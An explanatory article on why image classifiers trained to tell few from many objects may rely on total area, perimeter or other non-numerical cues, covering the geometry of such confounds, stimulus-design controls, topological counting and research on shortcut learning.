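# When image classifiers track area or circumference instead of the number of objects

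## How a network can be right about number without counting

A neural network that has learned to sort pictures by how many objects they show may be measuring some other property that rises with number, such as the amount of white in the picture. Suppose every picture shows white circles of one size on a black square. Pictures with 1 or 2 circles are labeled "few", pictures with 6 or 7 are labeled "many", and the network has to learn to predict the label. *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks* (Kajić and Nematzadeh, 2023) uses generated images of this kind to test whether vision networks can tell small numbers from large ones. The images are 224 pixels on each side and the circles have a radius of 20 pixels, so each circle covers about 1,257 pixels (π × 20²). If the circles do not overlap, a "few" picture has at most about 2,500 white pixels and a "many" picture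 has at least about 7,500. A rule that labels a picture "many" whenever it has more than 5,000 white pixels therefore gets every picture right.

That rule doesn't refer to circles or any other objects. A single disc of radius 50 has about 7,900 white pixels, so the rule labels it "many". Seven dots of radius 10 have about 2,200 in total, so the rule labels them "few". The training images include neither picture, so neither mistake shows up during training.

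*Numerosity* is the number of separate objects in an image, as something to perceive or estimate. A *non-numerical cue* is any other measurable property of an image that can vary with number. Examples are total area (for white objects on black, the number of white pixels), total perimeter (the summed length of all the outlines), the size of a single element, and the convex hull (the smallest convex outline that encloses all the objects). A cue becomes a *confound* when it varies together with number in the training images, so that either would predict the label. In the circle pictures, total area and total perimeter are confounds, but element size is not, because it never changes.

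### Counting, subitizing and estimating

People, too, often get numbers right without counting. Counting means going through the items one by one, which is slow but exact. For up to about four items, people can tell the number at a glance, quickly and with almost no errors. Psychologists call this *subitizing*, a term coined in 1949 from the Latin *subitus*, "sudden", according to *Phenomenology, Quantity, and Numerosity*. For larger sets, a glance gives only an estimate.

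The error in an estimate of number grows with the number. Under *Weber's law*, the smallest difference that an observer can reliably notice is a fixed fraction of the quantity, or $\Delta N = wN$, where $w$ is the observer's Weber fraction. Adriano and Vande Velde (2026), in *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness effect in the ANS*, take 0.18 as an average human value and model the standard deviation of people's estimates as 0.18 times the true number. This gives a standard deviation of 1.8 for estimates of 10 dots and 3.6 for estimates of 20 dots. The difficulty of a comparison therefore depends on the ratio between the two numbers. Telling 10 from 20 is about as hard as telling 20 from 40, and much easier than telling 20 from 25.

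*Psychophysical evidence for the number sense* (Burr, Anobile and Arrighi, 2018) describes the limits of Weber's law. When items are too crowded for the eye to separate, observers see a texture, and the Weber fraction starts to fall as the number rises. The lower limit isn't fixed either, since estimation seems to extend into the subitizing range when something else occupies the observer's attention.

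The circle pictures don't require this precision. The closest comparison is 2 against 6, a ratio of one to three, which a rough estimator would manage easily. So a network can be right without counting in at least two ways. It can estimate number imprecisely, or it can measure area exactly, as the white-pixel rule does. The precision of its answers therefore doesn't show whether it counts or uses area, and finding out requires testing what the answers depend on.

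Convex hull, dot size, total surface area and density also sway people's judgements of number, as *From automatic integration to selective control* notes, so human vision is not a clean standard for networks. Researchers disagree about why these features have this effect. Adriano and Vande Velde describe two camps. One holds that the visual system segments a scene into discrete items and registers how many there are, whatever their size or shape. The other holds that it infers number from continuous features, without a dedicated mechanism for number. A similar worry arose earlier about people and animals, and many of the controls used with networks come from that work.

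### Image classifiers and how they learn

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple non-linear function, and outputs the result. The last layer gives one score per label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score.

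The weights start random, and training adjusts them. The experimenter supplies images with their correct labels. For each batch of images, a *loss function* measures how far the network's scores are from the correct labels, and an optimisation procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After thousands of steps, the network usually labels its training images correctly. Its decision rule is whatever the final weights compute, and nobody writes that rule down.

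Four types of network come up repeatedly in work on number:

- A *multilayer perceptron* connects every unit to every number in the layer before, and so begins with no information about which pixels are neighbours.
- A *convolutional network* slides small filters across the image, so that its early layers combine only pixels that lie close together.
- The *vision transformer*, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cuts the image into square patches, treats them like the words of a sentence, and relates every patch to every other through an operation called self-attention.
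- The *Swin transformer*, which Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Swin Transformer* (2021), restricts self-attention to small windows, shifts those windows from one layer to the next, and merges neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper.

These designs differ in which patterns they learn easily, but a far simpler network can easily learn the white-pixel rule. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, starts with models that map the input to the output through a single layer of weighted sums. It then adds hidden layers because these models make a strong assumption, that the labels depend linearly on the input. That assumption holds for the circle pictures, so a network can classify them by giving every pixel the same weight and comparing the sum to a threshold.

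### Why accuracy on similar images cannot separate two rules

After training, experimenters usually measure the network's accuracy on images it has not seen. If they make these images by the same rule as the training images, this is an *in-distribution test*. Such a test can detect memorisation. Kajić and Nematzadeh trained on 400 images per set, and a network that had merely memorised those 400 would do badly on new ones. However, the test cannot detect that a network is using the white-pixel rule.

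Let $P$ be the process that generates the pictures, $x$ a picture, $y$ its label, and $f(x)$ the answer that a decision rule $f$ gives. Training looks for a rule with low expected loss,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for answering $f(x)$ when the correct label is $y$. Now take two rules. The rule $f_{\text{number}}$ counts the circles and answers "many" from four upwards. The rule $f_{\text{area}}$ compares the white pixels with 5,000. On every picture that $P$ can produce, $f_{\text{number}}(x) = f_{\text{area}}(x)$. The penalty depends on a rule only through its answer, so the two have exactly the same expected loss. They also get the same mark on each test picture drawn from $P$, which means that a million test pictures separate them no better than ten.

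Even testing numbers that were absent from training does not distinguish the area rule from the counting rule if the circles keep their size. Three circles make about 3,770 white pixels and four make about 5,030, so both rules switch from "few" to "many" between three and four.

(There is a small complication. In practice the loss depends on the network's graded scores and not only on its final answers, so training may well favour one rule over the other. But it does so because of how easily the weights can reach that rule, and this has nothing to do with which rule the experimenter had in mind.)

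D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. On their account, a good score on such data guarantees average performance on future data from the same source. That is enough for a network that will only ever see equal circles on black. But the claim that a network "can tell few from many" also covers pictures from other sources, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

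### Shortcuts and transfer tests

The standard name for a rule like the white-pixel rule is a *shortcut*, a term from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). In that paper, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. A shortcut for number works on the training images and similar test images, but fails once the feature it relies on no longer varies with number.

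Their definition is part of a nested classification of decision rules, and the circle pictures illustrate each level. Most possible rules do not fit even the training data. For example, the rule "answer 'many' if there is any white at all" is wrong for half the pictures. Some rules, such as a lookup table, fit only the training images. Others also fit new images of the same kind, including both the counting rule and the white-pixel rule. Of these, only the intended rule, counting, still works when the images change in ways that should not matter.

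Geirhos and colleagues give an example close to the case of number. A network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, the stars are larger than the moons, and the two appear in different corners of the image. The network could therefore separate them by at least three rules, using shape, location, or the number of white pixels. Tests on similar pictures cannot show which rule it uses.

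They point out that which rule is the intended one depends on the observer. The words "few" and "many" mean something to the experimenter, but in the network they are only two output positions. If the same pictures were labeled "dark" and "bright", the white-pixel rule would be the intended solution and counting would be the unintended one. A network that measures area has not malfunctioned, because it has solved the problem the data posed, though that was not quite the problem its designers thought they had set.

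Geirhos and colleagues list several earlier terms for the phenomenon, among them "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unwitting movements. Comparative psychologists call it *unintended cue learning*. In one of the paper's examples, which rests on a personal communication, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were using the smell of the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour.

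D'Amour and colleagues distinguish cases like the circles, where the intended rule and the shortcut fit the training data equally well, from cases where the shortcut fits better. Their example of the second kind is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information that the lesion alone might not, so the most accurate rule for that data had to use it. A network that counted the circles would be as accurate on its training data as one that used the shortcut. One might therefore hope that training produces a network that counts, but a perfect score is no evidence that it has.

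A *transfer test*, which uses images that follow a different rule from the training images, would provide evidence of whether the network uses number. To break the link with area, the experimenter can hold the total white area constant and shrink the circles as their number goes up. If the total is always 4,000 pixels, the white-pixel rule labels every picture "few" and scores 50 per cent on a test with equal shares of "few" and "many", which is chance level. A rule based on number is unaffected.

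Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explain such a test using a grid with one property along each side, here number and total area. The training images all lie on the diagonal, from few circles with little white to many circles with much white. With only these images, they argue, no method can work out which property the task is about, so the missing information has to come from elsewhere. Images off the diagonal (few circles with much white, or many with little) supply it. To diagnose a trained network, one labels these off-diagonal images twice, once by number and once by area, and checks which labels its answers match.

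A network may also score poorly on a transfer test because constant-area images contain circles of sizes that were not in its training images, and it may respond erratically to anything unfamiliar. The pattern of errors can help separate this explanation from area tracking. A network that tracks area should answer "few" whenever the white area is low and "many" whenever it is high, while random errors would not follow area.

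A good score on a transfer test rules out only the cues that the test separates from number. With total area held constant, the total perimeter of the circles still rises with their number, so a network that measured outlines would pass. No set of images can rule out every cue at once because, as Adriano and Vande Velde note, two sets that differ in number cannot physically match in every continuous feature.

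## How area, perimeter and number are tied together

For equal discs that do not overlap, two formulas show why no set of pictures can vary number alone. If a picture shows $N$ discs of radius $r$, its total area $A$ and total circumference $C$ are

$$A = N\pi r^2, \qquad C = 2\pi r N.$$

Once the experimenter has chosen $N$, only $r$ is left to adjust. Adjusting it can hold one cue constant, but the others then have to change.

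### Holding one cue constant

A *stimulus set* is a group of images that all follow one rule. The simplest rule for discs is to keep the radius the same across all images, so total area and total circumference both grow in proportion to the number of discs, $N$.

Keeping the total area constant requires a radius of $r = \sqrt{A/(\pi N)}$, and putting this radius into the formula for circumference gives

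$$C = 2\pi N\sqrt{\frac{A}{\pi N}} = 2\sqrt{\pi A N}.$$

The total circumference therefore grows as the square root of the number. If the experimenter holds the total circumference constant instead, the radius is $r = C/(2\pi N)$ and the area becomes

$$A = N\pi\left(\frac{C}{2\pi N}\right)^2 = \frac{C^2}{4\pi N},$$

which falls as the number rises.

The table shows what these rules give for three sets of pictures. All three sets include the same picture of seven discs of radius 10. Lengths are in pixels and areas in square pixels.

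| Stimulus set | Quantity | 1 disc | 2 discs | 6 discs | 7 discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed element size | Radius | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed element size | Total area | 314 | 628 | 1,885 | 2,199 |
| Fixed element size | Total circumference | 63 | 126 | 377 | 440 |
| Fixed total area | Radius | 26.5 | 18.7 | 10.8 | 10 |
| Fixed total area | Total area | 2,199 | 2,199 | 2,199 | 2,199 |
| Fixed total area | Total circumference | 166 | 235 | 407 | 440 |
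| Fixed total circumference | Radius | 70 | 35 | 11.7 | 10 |
| Fixed total circumference | Total area | 15,394 | 7,697 | 2,566 | 2,199 |
| Fixed total circumference | Total circumference | 440 | 440 | 440 | 440 |

Removing one cue creates another. With total area fixed, the white pixels no longer separate "few" (1 or 2) from "many" (6 or 7), but the radius of any single disc does: above 15 means "few", below 15 means "many". Real stimulus sets show the same thing. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses* reports a correlation of −0.890 between the area of an item and the logarithm of the number in a set with constant total area. (The dependence is exact, since item area is total area divided by number. The coefficient falls short of −1 only because it measures how well a straight line fits, and this relation is a curve.)

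With total circumference fixed, area is a usable cue again, but now more objects means less area. The single disc covers seven times as many pixels as the seven small ones combined, so a network could learn to label images with less white as "many".

Training a network on one of these sets and testing it on another does not necessarily show whether it counts objects. For example, a rule that answers "many" whenever the outlines add up to more than 300 pixels is right on every picture in the fixed-size and fixed-area sets, so a network that measures outlines could train on either set and pass a test on the other. The rule fails only on the fixed-circumference set, where it answers "many" for every picture.

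Number is still tied to other quantities when items are shown one after another, as Leibovich and Henik (2013) point out in *Magnitude processing in non-symbolic stimuli*. More items take longer to show unless they are shown at a faster rate. The same is true when a monkey hears pieces of food drop into a container.

### Number from two continuous sums

Total area and total circumference together contain more information than either does alone. For equal discs,

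$$\frac{C^2}{4\pi A} = \frac{4\pi^2 r^2 N^2}{4\pi^2 r^2 N} = N.$$

The radius cancels, so this ratio gives the right number for every picture in the table, whichever rule produced it.

Computing the ratio doesn't require finding the discs. A program can get $A$ by counting white pixels and something proportional to $C$ by counting the places where a white pixel borders a black one. On a square grid, the outline of a disc is about $8r$ long, not $2\pi r$, because it runs in steps, but this inflates every answer by the same factor and so doesn't change their order. A network that computed the ratio would pass tests on all three stimulus sets without separating one object from another. Perfect scores on all three therefore rule out that the network uses area alone or circumference alone, but it could still be combining the two.

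The formula is a special case of a relation in Kluth (2015), in *Intrinsic dimensionality in vision*, for equal objects of any shape. Let $q$ be the area of one object divided by the square of its perimeter. Enlarging the object leaves $q$ unchanged, and so

$$N = q\,\frac{(\text{total perimeter})^2}{\text{total area}}.$$

For a disc, $q = 1/(4\pi)$, but Kluth points out that $q$ depends strongly on shape. With a formula set up for discs, each square counts as $4/\pi$, or about 1.27, objects. A U-shape, whose outline is long for its area, counts as about three, so three U-shapes would look as numerous as nine discs.

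Unequal sizes cause a different error. For discs with radii $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the total circumference is $2\pi\sum r_i$ and the total area is $\pi\sum r_i^2$, so

$$\frac{C^2}{4\pi A} = \frac{\left(\sum r_i\right)^2}{\sum r_i^2} \le N.$$

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two sides are equal only when all the radii are. Six discs of radius 10 and one of radius 30 give $90^2/1{,}500 = 5.4$ instead of 7. The same expression can be written as

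$$\frac{N}{1 + (s/m)^2},$$

where $m$ is the mean radius and $s$ the standard deviation of the radii. This form matters for the design of tests. If the radii vary in every picture, but always by the same proportion, the formula undercounts by a constant factor and still puts the pictures in the right order. To catch a network that uses it, an experimenter has to vary the *spread* of the radii separately from the number.

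Simple operations can convert a measure of area into a measure of number, though trained networks may or may not compute exactly this ratio. In *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, Park and Huber (2022) built an untrained one-layer model. Its filters come in six sizes, and each responds to the contrast between a small patch of the image and its surroundings. The summed output of the filters tracked total area. Park and Huber then divided each unit's response by the pooled responses of its neighbourhood, a step called divisive normalisation. After this step, the summed output tracked number, even though the model never separates one dot from another. Its slope (relative to the baseline) was 0.58 for number, 0.06 for dot size and 0.03 for dot spacing.

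### A space with three axes

Each rule in the table allows only one radius for each number of discs. An experimenter can do better by letting the radius vary freely and tracking how every cue changes. *The Neural Basis of the Number Sense* (DeWind, 2014) gives a scheme for this, which researchers developed for arrays of dots in experiments on people and monkeys.

The scheme separates *intrinsic* features, which belong to the individual dots, from *extrinsic* features, which belong to the array as a whole. An extrinsic feature equals the number of dots, $N$, times the matching intrinsic feature. For example, total area is $N$ times the area of one dot. The program places the dots inside an invisible circle of radius $R$, and the area of this circle is the field area. The field area is $N$ times the *sparsity*, which is the field area per dot.

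Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so that

$$\log N = \log(\text{total area}) - \log(\text{element area}).$$

On a plot of log total area against log element area, number increases along one diagonal. DeWind uses the perpendicular diagonal as a new measure, Size. Its logarithm is the sum of the two log areas, so Size is total area times element area. Likewise, Spacing is field area times sparsity. With the number of dots fixed, raising Size enlarges the dots without moving their centres, and raising Spacing moves them apart without enlarging them.

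Every other feature of an array of equal dots then follows from number, Size and Spacing. Total perimeter shows how. Writing $S$ for Size, the definition gives $S = N\pi r^2 \times \pi r^2 = N\pi^2 r^4$. Solving for the radius gives $r = S^{1/4}\,\pi^{-1/2}\,N^{-1/4}$, and so

$$\text{total perimeter} = 2\pi r N = 2\sqrt{\pi}\;S^{1/4}N^{3/4}.$$

This agrees, constant included, with the relations that Park and Huber list and with those in Park, in *Flawed stimulus design in additive-area heuristic studies*. Each feature is a product of powers of number, Size and Spacing, with these exponents:

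| Feature | Formula | Number | Size | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element area | $\pi r^2$ | −½ | ½ | 0 |
| Total area | $N\pi r^2$ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Element perimeter | $2\pi r$ | −¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| Total perimeter | $2\pi r N$ | ¾ | ¼ | 0 |
| Field area | $\pi R^2$ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Sparsity | $\pi R^2/N$ | −½ | 0 | ½ |
| Coverage | $N r^2/R^2$ | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| Closeness | $\pi^2 r^2 R^2$ | 0 | ½ | ½ |

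Coverage is the share of the field that the dots fill, and closeness is the overall scale, which increases as if the viewer were zooming in on the picture. If the number of dots doubles while Size and Spacing stay the same, total area rises by 41 per cent, total perimeter rises by 68 per cent and the area of each dot falls by 29 per cent.

The disc sets from earlier are lines in this space. Size grows in proportion to $N$ in the fixed-size set, falls as $1/N$ in the fixed-area set, and falls as $1/N^3$ in the fixed-circumference set. DeWind instead spread the pictures over a block of the space. Number, Size and Spacing each took 13 levels over a fourfold range, with numbers from 8 to 32. The thesis pairs seven of the number levels with seven Sizes and seven Spacings, and the other six with six of each, which makes 343 + 216 = 559 combinations. For each comparison of two arrays, the program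 drew the ratios of number, Size and Spacing independently. *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* applies the same three axes to neural networks.

Size is independent of number in such a set, but total area and total perimeter are not, because number is part of both. If log number and log Size vary independently and equally widely, the exponents imply correlations with log number of 0.71 for log total area and 0.95 for log total perimeter. A network that measured only outlines would therefore do very well on these pictures overall, but it would go wrong on particular pairs, such as a few large dots against slightly more small ones. The design is useful because it includes many such pairs and records exactly where each one lies.

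Park discusses the strong link with perimeter and describes another way to define Size, as total perimeter times element perimeter. Total perimeter then grows only as the square root of number. Total area drops out of the relation with number entirely, since

$$2\pi r N \times 2\pi r = 4\pi^2 r^2 N = 4\pi A,$$

so that fixing this kind of Size fixes the total area. The cost is a wider range of areas. When Size varies by a factor of four at a given number, total area now also varies by a factor of four, where under the original definition it varies by two.

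The three axes describe equal dots scattered at random, and they also have no coordinate for shape, the spread of sizes within a picture, or clustering. Field area is only a proxy for the convex hull, although DeWind notes that, over many pictures, it correlates closely with the smallest circle around all the dots. *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments* uses the convex hull itself.

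### Varying the cues from trial to trial

Other methods vary all the cues and try to ensure that none of them predicts number across the whole experiment. The picture with more objects has the larger total area in some trials and the smaller in others. Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012) used controls of this kind in *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, so that no single visual property was informative about number. The cues still influenced people's estimates. Gebuis and Reynvoet had argued in earlier work that people combine several cues when they compare two sets.

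Geometry limits how uninformative the cues can be. Total area is always the number times the average element area, even when the elements differ in size or shape. Taking the covariance of both sides of the logarithmic version with $\log N$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log N) = \mathrm{Cov}(\log A, \log N) - \mathrm{Cov}(\log a, \log N),$$

where $a$ is the average element area. The left side is positive whenever the number varies at all, so the two covariances on the right cannot both be zero. At least one of the two areas must remain correlated with number.

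Total area and average element area can both correlate only weakly with number if they vary much more than number does. If the standard deviation of each log area is five times that of log number, for example, their correlations with log number can be as weak as 0.1 and −0.1, so neither area alone predicts number well. But total area divided by average element area still gives the number exactly. A control that removes each cue separately therefore cannot exclude a rule that combines two of them. Leibovich and Henik make a related argument that the usual controls for continuous cues rest on a hidden assumption that people rely on a single cue throughout the experiment, so that making this cue unreliable leaves them with only number.

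The wide range of areas may cause a problem, at least for people. Park warns that perception adapts to whatever varies most. If the numbers run only from 20 to 26 while total area varies by a factor of five, observers are likely to become more sensitive to area, the very cue the control should neutralise. Stricter controls can also change the measurement. In *Visual stimulus parameters seriously compromise the measurement of approximate number system acuity*, Szűcs, Nobes and colleagues (2013) controlled the visual cues more strictly than usual, so the cues agreed with number in some trials but not in others. An average score over such trials mixes those where a cue helps with those where it doesn't.

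A more transparent option is to cross number completely with one cue. Kluth and Zetzsche (2015), in *Numerosity as a topological invariant*, provide image sets that pair every number from 1 to 32 with each of eight levels of total area, with 200 pictures for each combination, or 51,200 per set. Total area then carries no information about number. By the covariance formula, average element area must therefore fall as number rises, and for these levels its logarithm has a correlation of about −0.79 with log number. The sets come in several shapes, including rectangles, discs, concave figures and random outlines, so a rule that depends on shape, such as $C^2/(4\pi A)$, should be detectable when the experimenter switches from one set to another.

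### Number as a topological property

Unlike all the cues so far, number stays the same when an object grows or changes shape. Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies such properties, which are unchanged by any stretching or bending that doesn't tear things apart or glue them together. Kluth, in work with Christoph Zetzsche, treats an object as a connected region separate from its surroundings, so the number of objects is the number of *connected components*, or separate pieces.

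Computer programs find this number by giving each piece its own label and counting the labels. Kluth considers such procedures a poor model of human vision because they work largely step by step, and many take longer when there are more objects, whereas people's estimates at a glance do not. Kluth therefore looks for a quantity that could be computed by adding up many local measurements made in parallel.

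The curvature of the outlines turns out to be such a quantity. Curvature is the rate at which an outline changes direction, in angle per unit of length. A disc of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$ all the way round, and its outline has length $2\pi r$, so the total is

$$\frac{1}{r}\times 2\pi r = 2\pi,$$

whatever the radius. A small disc has less outline than a large one, but the outline bends more sharply by exactly the right amount. The result also holds for irregular shapes, because anyone who walks once round a closed outline without crossing their own path turns through one full circle in total. If the outline has a dent, the walker turns the wrong way for a while and has to make up for it elsewhere.

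To count objects without holes, one can add up the curvature of all the outlines in the picture and divide by $2\pi$. Straight edges contribute nothing, so the sum avoids the errors that perimeter causes. For shapes made only of right angles, the calculation reduces to counting corners. Kluth subtracts the corners that point inward from those that point outward and divides by four. A square has four outward corners, which gives 4/4 = 1. An L-shape has five outward corners and one inward corner, which gives (5 − 1)/4 = 1.

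Holes change the result. To add up curvature consistently, the walker must keep the white region on the same side throughout, say the left. That means going anticlockwise round the outer edge of a ring, for a total of $+2\pi$, and clockwise round the edge of the hole, for $-2\pi$. The contributions cancel, and a ring counts as zero. The corner rule agrees: a square frame has four outward corners on the outside and four inward corners around the hole. In general,

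$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int \kappa\, ds = \text{components} - \text{holes},$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature and the integral runs along every outline in the picture. The right-hand side is known as the *Euler characteristic*. Seven discs and seven rings together give 7, and a figure eight, with its two holes, gives −1.

Methods that all count discs correctly can give different answers for a ring. A program that labels connected pieces counts a ring as 1, and the curvature sum gives 0. The area-and-perimeter formula gives $(R+\rho)/(R-\rho)$ for a ring of outer radius $R$ and inner radius $\rho$, which is 3 if the hole is half as wide as the ring. Kluth accepts the restriction to objects without holes in exchange for a parallel method, and suggests testing people on objects with holes.

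*Statistical Invariants of Spatial Form*, by Zetzsche, Gadzicki and Kluth, presents an earlier version of the idea, which adds up signed contributions from the corners of right-angled shapes. It returned 1.0, 2.99, 4.0 and 1.01 on four test images. The later model in Kluth's thesis takes greyscale images, treats brightness as the height of a surface, and combines the curvature of that surface with the curvature of the objects' edges. On plain shapes it returned roughly 0.85 to 1.04 for single objects and 1.80 for a pair of discs. It increasingly undercounted as the number of objects grew, which Kluth attributes to the initial blurring of the image, which can wipe out small objects and merge close ones. When Kluth and Zetzsche added noise to the model's filters, its Weber fraction for rectangles was about 0.17, near the human values they cite. They chose the noise level from estimates of how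 much information single neurons transmit, so the match makes the mechanism plausible for human vision but doesn't show that people use it.

The model's clearest prediction concerns objects that touch. If a line 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels long joins two separate discs of radius 20 pixels, total area rises by less than 2 per cent and total perimeter by about 14 per cent, but the curvature sum falls from 2 to 1. An area-meter's estimate of number should hardly change, a perimeter-meter's should rise slightly, and that of a system that follows connectedness should fall, as people's estimates do when lines connect the dots. Joining three discs into a triangle with three such lines leaves one piece with one hole, and the curvature sum drops from 3 to 0.

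## Why networks tend to pick the easier cue

Area, perimeter and number can all separate the "few" circle pictures from the "many" ones, but they need different amounts of computation. Let $n_1$ be the number of white pixels in a picture, $n_2$ the number of pairs of white pixels that share a side, and $n_4$ the number of two-by-two blocks that are entirely white. Then

$$\text{area} = n_1, \qquad \text{perimeter} = 4n_1 - 2n_2, \qquad \text{pieces} - \text{holes} = n_1 - n_2 + n_4.$$

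The perimeter is four sides for each white pixel, minus two for each neighbouring pair, because the two sides where the pixels meet are inside the object. The last formula is a pixel version of the curvature sum. It gives the number of objects as long as none has a hole and objects that touch only at a corner count as separate.

Area depends on single pixels, perimeter on pairs of pixels, and this measure of number on blocks of four. A single linear unit's output for two white pixels is always the sum of its outputs for each one alone. Area adds up in the same way, but perimeter doesn't, because one white pixel has a perimeter of 4 and two side by side have a perimeter of 6, not 8. Number doesn't either, since two adjoining pixels make one object. To measure perimeter, a network needs filters that compare neighbouring pixels, then a nonlinear step that takes the absolute value of each difference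 before the results are added up. Measuring number takes more still, such as units that respond to corners.

Training also finds the area rule quickly. If a linear unit starts with all its weights at zero, the first training step adds a small multiple of every "many" picture to the weights and subtracts the same multiple of every "few" picture. The circles lie in random places, so over many pictures they average out to a nearly even grey. A typical pixel is white in about 16 per cent of the "many" pictures and 4 per cent of the "few" ones. The step therefore raises all the weights by roughly the same amount (a little less near the border, where fewer circles reach). The unit's output is then already close to a measure of white area, and training only has to set the threshold.

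### Predictivity and availability

How well a cue predicts the label matters too. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training set, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the circle pictures, area and number both have 100 per cent predictivity, but area is more available.

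To study the two properties separately, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data with two hidden features, a "core" feature and a potential shortcut. The core feature's sign matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and the shortcut's sign matched it no more often than that. Each feature was a single number, which they multiplied by a random direction in a 100-dimensional input space. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor, so that it accounted for more of the input's variation.

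They then needed a way to tell when a network relies on the shortcut *too much*. The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would make some use of both. Hermann and colleagues therefore tested each trained network on a grid of 900 feature combinations and computed its reliance on the shortcut. This is +1 if the answers follow the shortcut alone, −1 if they follow the core feature alone, and 0 if they follow both equally. They computed the same score for an optimal classifier fitted to the same data, and took the difference:

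$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even though the more available feature was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers. Purely linear networks showed little of it, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

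Hermann and colleagues also derive this result mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, under simplifying assumptions that include very little variation within each class. In their formula, a network with the common ReLU nonlinearity is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's availability and $\mu$ is the distance of its class averages from zero, which rises with predictivity. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has $\mu = 1.04$. The weaker feature therefore has the greater influence once it is more than about 1.24 times as available. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size.

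The result for linear networks does not directly apply to area and number. Both features in that experiment were linear in the input and differed only in scale, whereas area and number differ in how much processing they need, and a linear unit learns area at once. Hermann and colleagues came closer to this difference in another experiment, where they gave both features the same scale but passed the core feature through extra random nonlinear layers, so that a network had to undo more steps to recover it. The networks again relied more on the feature that was easier to recover.

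### Large objects and total area

Hermann and colleagues also ran a version with pictures, each containing a circle and a square at random positions. The colour of each object encoded one of the two features. The square covered 400 pixels, and the circle covered one to five times as many. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, to predict the label. When both colours predicted the label equally well, the network's bias towards the circle's colour increased with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even if it predicted the label less well than the square's colour did.

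This result is suggestive, but it isn't evidence that networks prefer total area as a cue. Within each training set the circle had one fixed size, so its area carried no information about the label. The network used colour, and an object's size affected which object's colour it used. A network that estimates number from total area instead uses the amount of white itself as evidence. Both behaviours could have the same cause, since a feature that covers many pixels changes many inputs at once, but the experiment doesn't test this.

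The scoring rule can also produce a similar effect. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examines classifiers built from image generators. Such a classifier tries several captions and chooses the one that lets the generator reconstruct the picture with the least total error. Because the error is summed over pixels, large objects dominate the choice even when the question is about a small one. Here too, area determines how much an object influences the choice, although the question is not about area.

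Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, extend the idea of availability to realistic data. They describe training with the *neural tangent kernel*, a table of how strongly a training step on one picture changes the network's output for another. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the error splits into independent patterns, and each pattern shrinks as

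$$e^{-\eta\lambda t},$$

where $t$ is training time, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the pattern in the kernel. A pattern with ten times the strength disappears ten times as fast. Lim and colleagues measure the availability of a labelling by how well it lines up with the strong patterns. On photographs of birds and of celebrities' faces, the labelling that a network actually learned had higher availability than the correct one. In a simpler test they placed a square patch in the corner of pictures of digits as a shortcut, and its availability rose with its size, from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

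In their analysis, even a linear network gives the shortcut extra weight when most training examples carry it and the examples within each group vary noticeably. The effect disappears only if this variation is very small, as Hermann and colleagues assume in their theory.

### Several cues that work equally well

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested which cue networks learn when several predict the class equally well. Each small picture showed a single simple shape on black, and the pictures varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation. In the training set all four properties changed together, so any one of them was enough for a perfect score. For example, every picture in one class might show a small blue square at one angle. At test time the researchers showed every combination of the properties and scored the answers against each property separately.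 With three classes, a network that follows colour alone scores 100 per cent when marked by colour and 33.3 per cent when marked by any other property.

Scimeca and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron, a 20-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points. All three relied mostly on colour, with scores near 100 per cent. The convolutional network also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the label, scale became the dominant cue.

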